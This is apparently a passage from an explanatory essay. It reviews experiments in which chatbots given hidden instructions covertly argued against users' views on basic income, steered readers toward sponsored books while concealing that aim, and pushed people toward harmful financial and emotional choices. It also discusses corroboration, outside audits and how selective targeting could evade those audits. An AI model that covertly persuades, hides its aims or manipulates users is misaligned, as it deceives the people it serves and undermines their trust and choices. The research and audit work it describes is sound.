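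### Eight weeks of covert argument

Grok's answers were easy to notice because they were unrelated to the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a familiar assistant waits for a suitable moment to persuade. They built their own chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks for tasks such as planning trips and checking facts. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks.

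For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was supposed to mention the idea at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. The other two groups used the normal assistant. One of them, with 632 people, also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

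The eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. Velez and colleagues estimate that in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have changed the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The covert effect on attitudes was statistically significant in the one-sided test they had planned, but its 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069, and the estimated 1-point change in the vote could easily be due to chance.

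The effect was small partly because the assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income, which it mentioned in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the participants it was supposed to persuade had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics for everyone. Even so, 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw one.

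The rarity of the covert arguments explains only part of the gap. Adjusting for the people the assistant never reached roughly doubles the effect, to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats suggested more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those whose chats suggested the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits the earlier evidence that AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of apparent facts.

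Timing probably exaggerates the contrast as well. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, but many participants had seen their last covert argument days or weeks before they were surveyed. Among people who had an opening in the last 24 hours, the adjusted effect of covert argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, and people with recent openings may differ from the rest. But persuasion usually fades, and the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect would have lasted a month.

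### What the users noticed

People who received the covert arguments rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more eager to persuade, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial deterrent, because a company that manipulates its users may lose them.

That deterrent looks weak. Participants trusted the assistant as much as the control group did and sent it about as many messages, although they were paid to keep using it. A difference of 0.13 points can be detected in an average over hundreds of people, but a single user probably wouldn't notice it.

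The study supports a fairly confident conclusion about one kind of takeover, in which someone adds a cautious political instruction to a general assistant. It is less informative about what a more determined company could do. The researchers changed only the instructions, whereas a company could also train the model to persuade or steer it towards biased sources. Participants had used the assistant for only a month, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive content. On the other hand, the researchers picked an issue on which few Americans hold firm views, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive ones.

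An earlier test on the same service shows that a covert instruction works much better when the user raises the topic. For one task, the researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a similar hidden instruction to present social media favourably. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and by 0.10 when measured three weeks later.

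### Assistants that people ask to choose

An assistant has that kind of opportunity whenever someone shops with it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 Americans who read e-books each picked a book they expected to receive afterwards. The researchers had randomly marked one in five books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

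The detection score in the table is the average share of correct answers when people named the books they thought the system had promoted. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
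| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

About 20% of participants would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Listing the sponsored books first barely raised that share, but it more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade. Telling the chatbot to conceal its aim made it less effective, mainly because it described the other books more fairly. The concealing chatbot still raised the share by about 14 percentage points compared with one that only listed sponsored books first, and only 14.6% of participants reported any bias.

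The chatbots rarely made anything up. They wrote roughly 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and added doubts and caveats when describing its rivals. Playing down the alternatives predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored books did, although the researchers didn't vary these tactics separately. Requiring chatbots to make only true statements would do little to prevent this, because accurate descriptions can still add up to a misleading comparison.

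The warning and labels reduced the share by 5.7 points, which could be chance. Judging by the reported margins of error, the true reduction is unlikely to be more than about 12 or 13 points. Since persuasion had added 34 points, the warning almost certainly didn't remove half of the effect, as the intent disclosure did in the British political experiment. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the researchers tested the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one.)

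The difference between the two warnings makes sense if people need something to replace the chatbot's advice. A voter who distrusts an argument about housing can fall back on an existing opinion, but someone choosing among five unfamiliar novels has little besides the descriptions, all written by the same chatbot. People may also not mind that a book is sponsored. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people swap their book for a dollar, the share keeping the book fell by only about 5 points. The sponsored books were chosen at random from well-liked titles, so participants lost little by following the advice, whereas a sponsored loan or medicine could do them much more harm.

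*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment, in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with either a neutral assistant or one that had a hidden aim and gave advice that was bad for them. In financial decisions, about 60% of those who talked to a manipulative assistant moved towards a harmful option, compared with 36% for the neutral one. In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict, the figures were about 42% and 13%. Giving the manipulative assistant explicit instructions on psychological tactics did not make it more effective. The groups were small, averaging fewer than 80 people, but the differences from the neutral group were large.

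These results are compatible with those of the eight-week experiment. In both studies, participants asked an assistant for help with a decision, and the researchers measured the result straight away. In the eight-week experiment, participants were usually asking about something else. A hidden instruction in a widely used assistant is therefore most dangerous on the subjects people ask it about, including purchases, money and personal conflicts. Politics is less exposed for now, mainly because few people ask about it. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

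### How much a second report is worth

The usual advice for someone who doubts a source is to find another one. This helps less if the same attack could have reached both.

Suppose a reader hears a surprising claim of a kind that is true 10% of the time. An uncompromised source asserts such a claim 95% of the time if it is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A compromised source always asserts it. A source has a 10% chance of being compromised.

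Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true and 900 are false. A source asserts a true claim with probability

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.955,

and a false one with probability

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145.

It therefore asserts 95.5 of the true claims and 130.5 of the false ones, on average. When the reader sees one report, the chance that the claim is true is 95.5 out of 226, or 42%.

If a second source is independent, the probabilities multiply. Both sources assert about 91 of the 100 true claims (100 × 0.955²) but only about 19 of the 900 false ones (900 × 0.145²), so the chance that a claim they both assert is true rises to 83%.

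Now suppose that both sources share a single point of compromise, such as a password, so that an attacker controls either both or neither. They both assert a false claim with probability

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.102.

This gives about 92 false claims, 90 of which come from the compromise. About 91 claims are still true, so a claim has only a 50% chance of being true. A third report from the same group of sources wouldn't raise that chance further.

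| Evidence | No compromise possible | 1% chance of compromise | 10% chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 68% | 64% | 42% |
| Two independent reports | 98% | 97% | 83% |
| Two reports with a shared point of compromise | 98% | 89% | 50% |

The numbers are illustrative, and an attacker who takes over a real account may post one false claim among hundreds of true ones. But the comparison holds for a wide range of values. AP's main account and AP Mobile belong in the bottom row because the same attackers targeted both. The same row includes two pictures signed by the same faulty firmware, two chatbots that read the same altered page, and a chatbot and a checker that run on the same model.

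Silence from a second, independent source is also evidence. If the first source asserts the claim and the second doesn't, the chance that the claim is true drops from 42% to about 4%. AP's news wire provided roughly this check on the day of the hoax, because it belonged to the same agency but the attackers hadn't reached it. Silence is informative only once the second source has had time to report, which takes minutes for explosions at the White House and perhaps weeks for an obscure scandal.

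### Separate channels and working revocation

The AP case suggests that an organisation others rely on should keep at least one public channel with separate logins and staff, and tell people in advance where to find it. A reader or an AI agent can apply the same idea by asking what two sources have in common. For example, the White House was a better check on the AP post than any other AP account, since the same attacker could have taken over both accounts.

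Revocation needs a similar amount of preparation. The company that issues certificates has to be able to withdraw them, and the software that checks pictures has to look up whether a certificate has been withdrawn. Its developers also have to decide what happens when the look-up fails. If the software accepts the picture anyway, an attacker can easily defeat it by blocking the look-up, but if it rejects the picture, it will turn away genuine ones whenever the connection fails. The software should probably report "status unknown" instead, which a picture editor can treat as a reason to phone the photographer.

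### Published instructions and outside audits

Publishing an assistant's instructions lets outsiders see changes, but someone has to check that the published version is the one in use. If the developer sells access to the underlying model, an auditor can run that model with the published instructions, ask it and the public chatbot the same questions, and compare the answers. A consistent difference would suggest that the published instructions are incomplete.

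Velez and colleagues recommend regular audits of a chatbot's answers, because covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what it writes. If an assistant mentions its cause in 3.4% of ordinary conversations, the rate they report, an auditor who runs 100 conversations has about a 97% chance of seeing at least one mention. But one mention of basic income in a chat about jobs doesn't prove covert persuasion, since a normal assistant may bring it up too. The auditor would need to ask the same questions repeatedly over months and look for a change, a method that doesn't require guessing the topic in advance.

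A careful operator could make auditing harder by targeting only some users. The assistant in the experiment argued for or against basic income depending on each person's own view, so an auditor who pooled the transcripts would have found arguments on both sides. To detect this kind of targeting, auditors would need test accounts with their own histories and opinions. Commercial steering should be easier to find, because it comes up in every shopping conversation. Even the chatbots that tried to hide their aim wrote 29 more words about sponsored books than about the others.

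Based on the corroboration figures, this effort could be worthwhile. If audits cut the chance of compromise from 10% to 1%, the credibility of a single report rises from 42% to 64%. Two reports that share a weakness then reach 89%, compared with 83% for two independent reports before the audits. Salvi and colleagues want regulators to go further and consider requiring companies to separate the part of a shopping assistant that recommends products from the part that serves advertisers.

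None of this corrects what people have already read. A company can restore the old instructions within minutes, but users who saw the altered answers may never learn that they were altered. Nikon could email its registered users because it knew who had certificates, and a chatbot company that keeps logs could likewise find and notify the people who received altered answers. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments worked well, but they came within minutes, and nobody knows whether corrections made days later would work as well.
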